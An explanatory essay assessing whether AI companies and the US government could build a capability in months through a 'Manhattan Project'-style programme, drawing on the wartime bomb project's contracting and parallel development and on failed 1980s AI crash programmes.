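# Could AI companies and government build a capability in months? The Manhattan Project model and its wartime precedents

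## What an AI "Manhattan Project" means

People who call for an AI "Manhattan Project" think that, under urgent national need, competing AI companies and the US government could build in months a capability that would otherwise take years, or at least think it worth trying. The name comes from the programme in which the US Army, scientists and private firms built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. They usually mean a crash programme, which spends heavily and accepts waste to reach one goal as early as possible. The goal might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, or something much narrower, such as a system that finds and repairs flaws in a country's critical software before an attacker uses them.

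The phrase went from the AI industry to a presidential order in about a year and a half. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a national project, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before an essay in June 2024 brought it to a wider audience. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made such a project its top recommendation. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", a remark Gibbons (2026) cites in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a critique of nuclear analogies. President Trump made the comparison in an order in November 2025.

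These people did not all mean the same thing, and the differences matter a good deal for whether a proposal could work. Knowing what a programme would have to bring together helps explain why.

### What goes into a frontier model, and who has it

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In a training run, computers feed the model text, images or practice tasks and adjust the weights a little after each batch, so that the outputs gradually improve. Training requires processing power (compute), data, research methods and skilled people.

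Compute is the easiest of these to count, and most of it belongs to companies that rent it out. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* lists Google as the largest owner, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. Chinese companies together own just over 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that both get almost all their compute from cloud providers, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. This may be changing, since Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. But on the 2025 figures, a merged OpenAI and Anthropic would have rented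 nearly all its compute and owned hardly any chips, so the cloud companies would have to take part too.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Their combined share has likely risen since, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. The rest serves cloud customers and the owners' other businesses. A government could in principle redirect some of it, taking it from its current users.

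Data is harder to measure. In August 2026 the Commission reported that the leading US companies had largely used up the open internet as training material, while China was systematically collecting business, operational and physical-world data that web crawlers cannot reach. (This comes from 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Shanghai news site's unfriendly retelling of a Reuters story, so the emphasis may not be the Commission's own.) The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the federal scientific datasets as the largest collection of their kind in the world. If the open web is running out, data may be the main thing the government can offer that the companies lack. But scientific measurements would be more useful for a model that designs materials than for one that runs a software company.

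Research methods are the know-how that determines how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute and data. They include the design of the network, the mixture and order of the training material, and the practices that keep a long run from going wrong. Each company guards its methods and also its weights, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Companies now keep even basic facts secret. Our World in Data reports that about half of the "notable" models in Epoch AI's database have no estimate of training compute, and that many of the gaps are among the newest leading models. Of the models with an estimate, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has the highest, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Officials could not work out from public information what pooling would add, and neither could the companies unless they showed one another things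 they now hide.

The people who understand these methods best can and do change employers. In July 2026, 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a report by the analysts SemiAnalysis, listed two departures from Google. Noam Shazeer had gone to OpenAI. He co-invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had gone to Anthropic. SemiAnalysis blamed a shortage of compute inside Google, which had promised Anthropic up to a million of its chips with no right to take them back. This is a second-hand account of one firm's interpretation, and researchers leave jobs for many reasons. If the interpretation is right, a programme with enough chips might attract researchers without ordering anyone to move.

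The US government holds some useful data and some supercomputers, and private companies hold nearly everything else. Before any of the official proposals appeared, Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, contrasted AI with the bomb in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024). He argued that it was already too late for governments to monopolise the development of AI. To start an AI programme, the government would therefore have to negotiate with the companies or compel them to take part.

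### Three things people mean by it

Someone who asks for a Manhattan Project for AI may want a large public budget, a merged secret project, or just an urgent partnership.

The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, along with funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the top priority in the system that puts defence orders ahead of others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The companies would have received contracts and quicker deliveries but remained competitors. The commissioners did not ask them to merge, share research or work in secret, and did not say how much Congress should spend.

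They were also vague about the project's goal. Their definition of AGI begins with systems "as good as or better than" people and ends with systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half sounds more like superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. A contracting officer could not have used this definition to tell when the work was done. Critics attacked the premise. On the day of publication, a journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for such a race "threadbare".

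According to Lawfare, the bomb project took about 0.4% of US GDP a year, which would be roughly $100 billion today. That is no longer far more than the AI industry spends. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You calculates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic would spend almost $40 billion in a year. Public money on its own would therefore change less now than it would have when the Commission made its proposal.

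The proposal is no longer part of the current debate. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has chapters on data and on China's AI industry. The AI recommendations that Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists from it are defensive: security reviews for Chinese models with freely available weights in sensitive uses, and a requirement that exporters show their chip sales to China do not reduce American supply. The list does not include a crash programme for AGI.

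Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, meant something far more drastic. His essay *Situational Awareness* made the idea famous in June 2024. Fortune (2025) compares its purpose to that of the "Long Telegram", in which the American diplomat George Kennan tried to alert Washington to the Soviet threat. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), that Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and that a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected all this to be under way by some time between late 2026 and 2028. He thought a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and government, perhaps through defence contracts, was more likely than soldiers running the laboratories. He was describing a single project, meaning one organisation that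 merges the leading companies' AI development under government direction. Aschenbrenner called his main claim a prediction rather than a recommendation, but he also called the project the only sane option, which is hard to read as neutral.

The companies have not merged, but the window for Aschenbrenner's forecast has just opened and does not close until 2028, so the forecast has not failed. However, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's dated predictions against events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and a merger of rivals under government direction is a prediction about politics.

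The most official use of the phrase, in the White House's Genesis Mission order of 24 November 2025, is also the loosest. The order called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It set up a partnership, with the Energy Department building a shared AI platform for science from federal datasets, national laboratories' supercomputers and agreements with companies, universities and others. It also set a modest target. The energy secretary was to seek to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific challenge within 270 days, by late August 2026. The order does not call for a merger, and its aim is to apply AI to research rather than to reach AGI first.

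Companies have joined the Genesis Mission willingly. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that they had contributed that amount by October 2026, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google taking part as separate firms. They hope for revenue later, according to *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026). Federal agencies had committed just over $5 billion across 278 projects by July, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026), which is about half of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. A commentator at CAFE objected to the wartime language because the government owned the bomb and Congress had declared the war, whereas Genesis is a peacetime platform shared with private partners on commercial terms still to be settled.

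The three meanings affect the four inputs differently. A budget buys compute and perhaps people, but leaves each company's methods separate. The Genesis partnership adds federal data and some computing, but doesn't require companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to share anything with each other. Only the merged project would combine everyone's methods, weights and researchers, and if the money is already there, most of the hoped-for speed would have to come from combining them. A merger is also by far the hardest of the three to bring about, so a proposal that promises the speed of a merger but involves only a partnership deserves some suspicion.

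### What "feasible" has to mean

A programme is feasible only if it passes four tests, so showing that engineers could do the work is not enough.

The capability has to be technically possible in the time allowed, which depends on what is delaying it. A government can help with a shortage of chips or engineers, but extra money may not speed up work that is waiting for a new idea or for an experiment that takes a year to run.

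The programme has to be legally possible. Competition law limits what rival companies may agree among themselves, and officials need a statute to compel anyone and an appropriation to pay. Even a president in a hurry needs Congress to provide the money, so the Genesis order makes many of its tasks "subject to available appropriations".

An AI "Manhattan Project" has to build a capability faster than the companies would if left alone, and the companies will keep advancing in the meantime. By You's estimate, Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If a programme loses six months to contracts, security clearances and relocation, it has to make up those months before it saves any time.

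The programme also has to be governable, meaning that somebody accountable can direct it, find out what is happening inside it and stop it, including after it succeeds. The present arrangement is not a good model. Gibbons compares the heads of frontier AI companies with a US president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because they too individually make decisions that could eventually harm millions. Aschenbrenner wanted a government chain of command for much the same reason, though he admitted that he was not confident a government project would be competent. A merger might solve the problem Gibbons describes, but it might equally leave one person in charge of what several now control.

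Anyone setting up such a programme, or judging a plan for one, has to answer several questions, roughly in this order. What is the goal, and does it suit a crash programme? Should the companies merge, fund a joint body or only coordinate? What information will rivals share, and what would make them share it? Which laws let the companies cooperate, or let the government force them to? How much time would pooling compute save? Who may have access to which information, and who will monitor them? How will other countries, especially China, respond? At any point, the right decision may be not to go ahead.

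## How the Manhattan Project joined companies and government

For the Manhattan Project, the US Army paid large firms and universities to do separate parts of one job, without merging any companies. The firms did most of their work in government-owned factories, which cost far more than the science. The project is therefore a weaker precedent for a merged AI project than its name suggests, but the Army did get competing firms and many professors to work to one timetable.

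### Two slow years

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Each split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split more atoms in a chain reaction. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that a chain reaction might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible, and that he believed Germany was pursuing the research. The letter reached Roosevelt only in October, and he set up a small Uranium Committee that month. *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's short official history (Gosling, 2010), puts the first government spending at $6,000, in February 1940.

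For the next year or so university scientists did most of the work, mainly with money from private foundations, and they thought the committee moved too slowly. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, had more influence in Washington. In June 1940 he persuaded Roosevelt in less than ten minutes to create a national committee for war research. A year later he became head of the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organised most American civilian war research. But even Bush was not sure that uranium would matter in this war. In May 1941 a panel from the National Academy of Sciences told him that a bomb was possible at some indefinite date, but certainly not before 1945.

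British scientists changed Bush's mind. In July 1941 he received a draft report from their committee, codenamed MAUD, which had calculated that about ten kilograms of a rare form of uranium would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry. The committee thought the bomb could be ready in about two years. It took four, so the disappointing American panel had forecast the timing better. But the British had supplied a specific plan, and Bush took it to Roosevelt on 9 October. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, and to go no further without permission.

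After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt urged Bush at a meeting on 16 December 1941 to press ahead as fast as possible with the physics, the engineering plans and the first pilot plants, according to *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, a study of OSRD by two economists (Gross and Sampat, 2020). The Army would take over when the work was ready for full-scale production. This was about the closest thing to a starting order, though Gosling warns that no single decision created the project, which grew by small commitments.

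### Research contracts, then the Army

OSRD bought its uranium research from other organisations. Each contractor agreed to study a problem and report by a certain date, but chose its own method. Contracts were short, often six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Universities were supposed neither to gain nor to lose money, so OSRD paid their costs plus an allowance for overheads, at first set at 50% of labour costs (for companies it was 100%). Contractors nearly always started work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing the contract. Bush's staff had put speed ahead of getting the price right, and OSRD's accountants later found that about half of the largest contractors had received too much for overheads.

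The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 100 contracts for fission work with nearly 50 contractors. They were worth $19 million, less than 1% of what the bomb eventually cost, and paid for most of the early work on which approaches might succeed. The early contracts gave contractors first claim on any patents. Once a weapon looked likely, OSRD changed the terms so that the government decided who owned the patents.

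Bush arranged for the Army's Corps of Engineers to build the factories. The Army gave the job to Colonel James Marshall, whose New York office, the Manhattan Engineer District, gave the project its name. Marshall put off buying a site in Tennessee until he had studied it further, while the scientists begged him to buy it at once, and nobody had the authority to settle their disagreements. On 17 September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he had acted to obtain the site and secured a higher priority rating for materials.

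That rating mattered because wartime factories had more orders than they could fill. Like the DX rating that the USCC wanted for AI in 2024, it put the project's orders ahead of others, but the project still could not get goods that did not exist. One of the Tennessee plants ran short of electronic tubes, generators and regulators throughout 1943. Its magnets also needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to use for the windings instead.

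### Who did what

The bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235 and 99.3% uranium-238, so using uranium-235 meant separating it from the uranium-238, a process called enrichment. Plutonium, a new element, was made from uranium-238 inside a nuclear reactor (then called a "pile"). The Army built enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington State. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs.

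The table lists the main contractors. The costs are through the end of 1945 and come from the Brookings study of US nuclear weapons spending.

| Plant or laboratory | Job | Who did it | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Enrichment by gaseous diffusion | Kellex designed it and Union Carbide ran it; research at Columbia University | 512 |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Electromagnetic enrichment | Stone & Webster built it and Tennessee Eastman ran it; research at Berkeley | 478 |
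| S-50, Oak Ridge | Enrichment by thermal diffusion | H. K. Ferguson built it; research by the Navy | 16 |
| X-10, Oak Ridge | Pilot plant for plutonium | DuPont built it and University of Chicago scientists ran it | 27 |
| Hanford | Plutonium production | DuPont designed, built and ran it; research at Chicago | 390 |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design | Robert Oppenheimer directed it; the University of California supplied staff and materials | 74 |

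At the big plants, the government owned the site, the buildings and what they produced, while a company supplied the managers and engineers and hired the workers. No firm had to invest its own money in a factory with only one possible customer, and the Army did not have to develop its own expertise in chemical engineering. Other firms sold equipment to the plants. The competitors Westinghouse and General Electric both worked on Y-12.

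Many of these companies did not want the work. They already had large war contracts, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014) describes them as often coming in "kicking and screaming". The chemical company DuPont is the best-documented case. Unusually, it designed and built its own plants, and in the First World War it had built an explosives factory near Nashville and a town for 30,000 people. On 31 October 1942, Groves asked it to take on all plutonium production. *DuPont Company*, a history from the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), reports that DuPont's engineers spent a week reviewing the research in Chicago. They concluded that regular production might be possible in 1945 if every assumption turned out favourably, but they thought the odds were poor. Groves was encouraged that they had not refused, and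 he sent a letter of intent on 1 December, the day before the Chicago scientists achieved their first chain reaction.

The contract was cost-plus-fixed-fee, meaning that the government repaid the cost of the work and added a fee agreed in advance. A fixed price would have been reckless for a process nobody had ever run, and a fee set as a percentage of costs would have paid the company more for spending more. This arrangement avoided both problems, although it gave the contractor little reason to economise.

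DuPont set its fee at one dollar. Critics had called the company "merchants of death" after the First World War, and its managers feared being accused of war profiteering again. The company also gave the government all patent rights and said it would leave the atomic business after the war. Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*, a guide to the company's own archive, attributes its agreement solely to patriotism. That may be too generous, given the managers' worries about the company's reputation. In return, the government indemnified DuPont against any losses or liabilities, but the company had to give up technical staff it badly needed elsewhere. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement, and it turned down a plea from the secretary of war to stay beyond October 1946.

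DuPont could accept a fee of one dollar partly because it did not want the product. A frontier AI company would be handing over the technology its business depends on, so it would presumably ask for much more.

DuPont also insisted on complete control of the plutonium plants. Groves gladly agreed, because it spared him from refereeing between a company and a university. According to The Chemical Engineer's *History of Nuclear Engineering Part 2*, the Chicago physicists had expected to do all the development and design themselves and leave only construction to the engineers, and they complained that their laboratory was turning into a branch of DuPont. Each side turned out to need the other. DuPont gave up its own plan for a helium-cooled reactor because the scientists' water-cooled design was better. The scientists thought DuPont was overcautious for building in many spare fuel tubes. But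 when the first Hanford reactor started in September 1944, its power faded within hours because the reaction was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. Loading the spare tubes gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon.

### Several routes at once

In May 1942 the scientists in charge of the uranium work had to say which methods were worth building a factory for. Gross and Sampat quote an early historian who described the methods as "five horses running neck and neck". Three of the five methods sorted uranium atoms by weight.

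In the electromagnetic method, charged uranium atoms pass through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms curve more sharply, so they land in a different collector. The method separates them very well but very slowly. In 1940, a single laboratory instrument would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of the lighter atoms.

In gaseous diffusion, pumps push uranium hexafluoride gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes. Lighter molecules move slightly faster, so they get through more often. Speed varies with the inverse square root of molecular weight, and the two kinds of molecule weigh 349 and 352 units, so each pass raises the ratio of lighter to heavier molecules by only about 0.4%. Going from 0.7% uranium-235 to 90% takes about 1,700 passes even in theory, and each stage needs its own pumps and barriers. A centrifuge separates the gas by spinning it, as a cream separator does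 with milk.

The remaining two methods made plutonium, using either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons. Gosling treats these as one method and so counts four. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can extract it without sorting atoms by weight, but at Hanford they had to scale up a laboratory procedure about a billionfold.

The scientists could not tell which method was best, so they recommended pursuing all of them as fast as possible. This approach is called parallel development, and the experts' shifting opinions over the next two years are a good argument for it. The British committee had favoured gaseous diffusion and dismissed both plutonium and the electromagnetic method. The centrifuge received much of the early money for enrichment, but Westinghouse's test machines kept shaking themselves to pieces, and Groves's committee cancelled it in November 1942.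 The scientific committee was at one time tempted to rely entirely on the electromagnetic method. A few weeks later, a review panel led by Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at MIT, ranked gaseous diffusion first and wanted only a small electromagnetic plant.

Gaseous diffusion still had no usable barrier when, according to OSTI, construction of the K-25 plant began in June 1943. By mid-1944 even the British had given up on the method.

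The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, also had problems. Its vacuum tanks leaked, its welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets. In December 1943 Groves had to shut down the first of its "racetracks", large ovals of magnets and tanks that separated uranium isotopes. The first four did not run together until April 1944, four months late, and they produced much less than he had hoped.

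The project got help from thermal diffusion, a method it had turned down. Liquid uranium hexafluoride sits between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter molecules tend to gather near the hot wall and rise. The Uranium Committee had looked at the method in 1940 and lost interest, but the physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it for the Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb project. In April 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that Abelson's plant, even if it enriched uranium only slightly, could give Y-12 a better starting material. Groves gave the contractor 90 days to build a copy with 2,142 columns, compared with Abelson's 100.

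By then Groves had stopped trying to pick a single best method of enriching uranium. His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, worked out a schedule that passed uranium from plant to plant. The thermal diffusion plant and K-25, which finally had its barriers, did some of the early enrichment, and the second-stage racetracks at Y-12 brought the uranium up to weapons grade. Nobody had planned in 1942 to combine the methods, and it was possible only because Groves had kept the weaker ones going.

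Los Alamos had a similar escape. Its scientists first meant to set off both the uranium and plutonium bombs with a gun that fired one piece of material into another. In the summer of 1944 they confirmed that plutonium from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge contained an impurity, plutonium-240, which would make the pieces melt before they met. On 17 July they gave up the plutonium gun. That left implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. A small group had been studying it as a low priority, and Oppenheimer reorganised the whole laboratory around it. The method was uncertain enough to need a full test, named Trinity, which took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The United States dropped the untested uranium bomb, which still used a gun, on Hiroshima on 6 August, and a plutonium bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki three days later.

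### The money and the workers

The usual cost figure of $2.2 billion covers spending through the end of 1946. In a comment on historian Alex Wellerstein's blog post *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), a reader copied out the monthly spending from the standard official history, which adds up to $2.191 billion from August 1942 to December 1946. By the end of July 1945, just after the Trinity test, the Army had spent about $1.7 billion, more than half of it in 1944. Gosling's figure of $2.2 billion by the end of the war therefore looks too high.

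The Manhattan Project cost far more than expected. In November 1941 a scientific panel thought $50 million to $100 million would pay for separating enough uranium. In December 1942 Bush told Roosevelt to expect a cost of about $400 million, according to Wellerstein (2013) in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, or $500 million, according to Gosling. The final cost was at least four times that. Congress hardly examined the spending because very few members knew what the money was for.

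The Brookings table shows spending of $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, with 63% going to Oak Ridge, 21% to Hanford and 4% to Los Alamos. The rest went on raw materials, research elsewhere, overheads and heavy-water plants. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) also divides the costs into "plant" and "operations", with plant accounting for 73%. Wellerstein guesses that "plant" means construction and other one-off costs. If so, nearly three-quarters of the money went on setting up an industry that could make bombs, and about a quarter on running it.

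The workforce grew just as quickly, reaching a peak of 125,310 in June 1944, less than two years after Groves took over. But the project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, perhaps including some people who came back, because workers left almost as fast as recruiters found them. Average turnover among construction workers was 17% a month at Oak Ridge and 20% at Hanford, so Hanford had to replace the equivalent of its whole construction force every five months. Three workers resigned there for every one that managers dismissed. Illness was the most common reason for resigning, and others cited working conditions, living conditions or an illness in the family.

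An employer can survive turnover of 20% a month among carpenters and labourers, especially if it can recruit on Hanford's scale. The National Park Service's *About Hanford* puts recruitment for that site alone at nearly 100,000 people. Los Alamos was much smaller, with a couple of thousand people at most, and much harder to staff. Oppenheimer spent the first three months of 1943 travelling the country to persuade scientists to join. Several objected to working as Army officers, and one physicist, Robert Bacher, promised to resign the moment the laboratory became military, which it never did. An AI programme would depend mostly on people like Bacher, and it could not replace 20% of them every month.

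### What made it fast

Any explanation of the project's speed is partly a matter of judgement, because nobody can rerun it with one thing changed. The clearest candidate is that Groves overlapped stages that engineers normally complete in order. Stone & Webster broke ground for Y-12 a month before the design was settled, and DuPont started work on plutonium before anyone had achieved a chain reaction. Once the machinery was running, repairs used up some of the time saved, and Gosling attributes Y-12's breakdowns to the decision to skip a pilot plant.

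Plutonium did have a pilot plant, X-10. Its samples reached Los Alamos in the spring of 1944 and exposed the problem with the gun. Hanford's first plutonium did not arrive until February 1945. If the scientists had needed to wait for it, they would have had only about five months to make implosion work before the July 1945 test. Overlapping stages probably saved time overall, but skipping the small-scale trial looks much riskier.

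It also helped that one person could decide. In October 1942 Groves gave the Chicago scientists a week to choose a reactor design and told them that a wrong decision was better than none. His deadlines forced people to stop comparing options, though they were poor forecasts. He demanded the first racetrack at Y-12 by July 1943, and it was still leaking in December. Marshall, who ran the project before Groves, had much the same scientists but had not even managed to buy the land.

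The companies' experience probably mattered as much. DuPont, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman brought managers, engineers and working methods, and DuPont could draw on a research station that had grown large after its success with nylon. Groves used capacity that private industry had taken decades to build.

Some of the project's speed was due to luck. When it needed uranium ore, 1,200 tons were already stored on Staten Island in New York, and it expected to need only 150 tons up to the middle of 1944. The Navy happened to have kept working on thermal diffusion. DuPont had included the spare tubes as a precaution, and the project was lucky to have them because nobody had foreseen the xenon problem. The war also lasted long enough for the bomb to matter, though not against Germany, the enemy its makers had feared. Germany's own programme had made almost no progress, and the country surrendered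 ten weeks before Trinity.

Some of the Manhattan Project's apparent waste was insurance. The heavy-water plants cost $27 million and provided a backup that the Hanford reactors never needed. K-25 is harder to classify. It was the most expensive plant, but in the end it supplied only part of the enrichment for the wartime uranium bomb. The constant replacement of workers and the rust in the magnets were simply waste. Anyone who proposes to "accept waste" should specify which of these kinds they mean.

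### How many months?

The Trinity test came 71 months (almost six years) after Einstein's letter of August 1939, 43 months after the meeting of 16 December 1941, and 34 months after Groves's appointment in September 1942.

December 1941 is the fair starting point for comparison, because people who say that companies and government could build a capability "in months" are usually counting from the decision to go ahead. Counting from 1939 makes the project look too slow, since the government made little effort for the first two years. Counting from September 1942 leaves out most of a year in which OSRD supported the research, compared the routes and arranged for the Army to take over, and a new AI programme would have to do its own version of that work. A planner who already had a director, sites and contractors in place could argue for the September 1942 date, but that would still give nearly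 three years.

The Manhattan Project took about three years, so it is not evidence that companies and government can build a capability in months. An AI programme might take less time, because much of the work after 1942 was building factories, and the AI industry already has its nearest equivalent, data centres.

Some parts of the project took only months. DuPont broke ground for the X-10 pilot plant in February 1943, and its reactor was running on 4 November. The thermal diffusion plant missed its 90-day deadline but was finished in about six months, partly because K-25's power station could already supply the steam. In both cases somebody had already made the process work on a small scale.

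## Deciding whether the goal suits a crash programme

Heavy spending helps only once extra people and money can speed up the work, as they could for thermal diffusion by 1944. Anyone planning an AI programme therefore has to start by considering what it would build, and four questions help separate promising goals from hopeless ones.

A goal is better suited to a crash programme if the underlying science is known, even if it is incomplete. In 1941 nobody had separated uranium-235 in bulk or foreseen the trouble with plutonium, but physicists could estimate how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and had a list of problems that engineers could start on.

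A goal suits a crash programme better if someone can check whether it has been met. The Trinity test showed at once that implosion worked. Without some kind of test, managers cannot tell when to stop or which of several parallel routes to cut.

A goal suits a crash programme better when one customer will use the result. The Army, for example, ordered the bomb and took delivery of it. When thousands of buyers want different things, competing companies will usually serve them better than a government committee guessing at their needs.

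A crash programme is more likely to help when money or coordination is in short supply, because governments can provide both. They can't buy an idea that nobody has had yet, and if companies already have as much money as they can usefully spend, public funds mostly replace private ones.

This rule of thumb comes from a handful of cases, and a planner can sometimes work around a "no". Two AI projects of the 1980s suggest that a "no" is hardest to work around when the necessary science is missing.

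### Two false starts in the 1980s

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. It wanted to overtake American computer makers with machines that could reason from large stores of facts and converse in ordinary language. The ministry set up a research institute, ICOT, in Tokyo, and the big Japanese electronics companies lent it researchers. Over ten years the government spent more than ¥50 billion, roughly $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate.

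ICOT bet on logic programming. A programmer writes down facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer works out what follows from them. The researchers hoped that a machine with many processors drawing such inferences at once could handle knowledge and language. Their target was 100 million to a billion inferences per second.

They built parallel machines, with an operating system and a programming language, and trained many young researchers well. But they never achieved the conversation and general reasoning. Meanwhile, ordinary commercial computers had become so fast and cheap that few people wanted a special machine with unfamiliar software. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

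ICOT could measure inferences per second, but nobody knew whether any number of them would enable a computer to understand a sentence. There was also no customer waiting for the product. The companies that lent staff kept selling conventional computers to their own customers.

The Japanese project alarmed Washington, and in 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) puts its spending at about $100 million a year until 1993 and describes its aim as what people would now call AGI. That description is generous, because DARPA had promised specific systems: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy.

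DARPA had chosen a better goal than the Japanese ministry in two ways. Each of the armed services was an obvious customer, and anyone could see whether a vehicle stayed on the road. The vehicle followed roads slowly and in good conditions, but shadows could confuse its vision software. By the end of the decade DARPA had dropped it and was putting more emphasis on fast computers, some of which scientists used. A customer and a clear test had not made up for the immaturity of computer vision. Levin and Maas conclude that DARPA had misjudged how close the field was to achieving the goal.

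A larger budget probably would not have made either project succeed, although DARPA spent less than 1% of the roughly $17 billion a year that would have matched the Manhattan Project's share of GDP in the mid-1980s. Machines that see and converse arrived decades later, mainly through neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. Neither project took that as its main route, so even a hundred times the money would probably have gone largely into the methods they were already using, such as logic programming.

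### When a sprint can work

DARPA wrongly thought it had reached the stage that Levin and Maas call the "runway", where the main theoretical breakthroughs have happened, the remaining path is visible, and a massively funded engineering effort could finish the job within a few years. As a loose guide, they suggest that such an effort could shorten a path of more than ten years to about three and a half, as with the bomb, or at most eight, as with the Apollo moon landings.

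On the runway, a problem gains "surface area", meaning people can more easily divide it up and work on the parts at the same time. Early on, progress may depend on a few people having a series of ideas, each building on the last, so hiring a thousand more researchers won't help much. Later there are many separate problems, and a thousand researchers can take one each. Levin and Maas argue that even if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend the money on.

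In 2020 they thought AGI was most likely still short of the runway. They allowed that it might already be on it, if scaling up existing methods turned out to be enough, or that there might be no runway at all, if one unexpected discovery made existing technology sufficient. Part of their evidence was that no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although several technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. They reasoned that those companies would have been investing far more if anyone could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach.

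That evidence now points the other way, since Anthropic's compute alone costs billions of dollars every quarter. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, well-informed people now believe that spending more money brings progress, though they could be wrong, as DARPA was.

Some of the other signals that Levin and Maas proposed also look favourable. Progress depends heavily on equipment, which money can buy, and researchers get quick feedback on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the answer, though feedback is much slower when a system has to act in the physical world. Two signals are weaker. The first is an agreed list of the remaining problems. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect models to keep improving predictably with size, data and compute, which could bring superintelligence in three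 to five years. But Segal notes that other researchers are more sceptical, and expects progress to need new breakthroughs and different types of model.

The other weak signal is what Levin and Maas call the production function, a reliable estimate of how much capability a given amount of compute, data or time will produce. Companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, which makes this harder to estimate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds good evidence that this research is moving rapidly towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far that would accelerate AI as a whole.

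So the field is probably on the runway for automating much of AI research, but nobody can yet be sure whether it is for superintelligence. Even being on the runway is a weaker argument for a government programme than it was in 2020. Levin and Maas assumed that a sprint would cost something like $80 billion a year, effectively beyond private means. At its latest quarterly rate, Anthropic alone would spend almost half that in a year. If the path is clear, companies are probably sprinting already, and supporters of a state programme would have to show that it could go faster.

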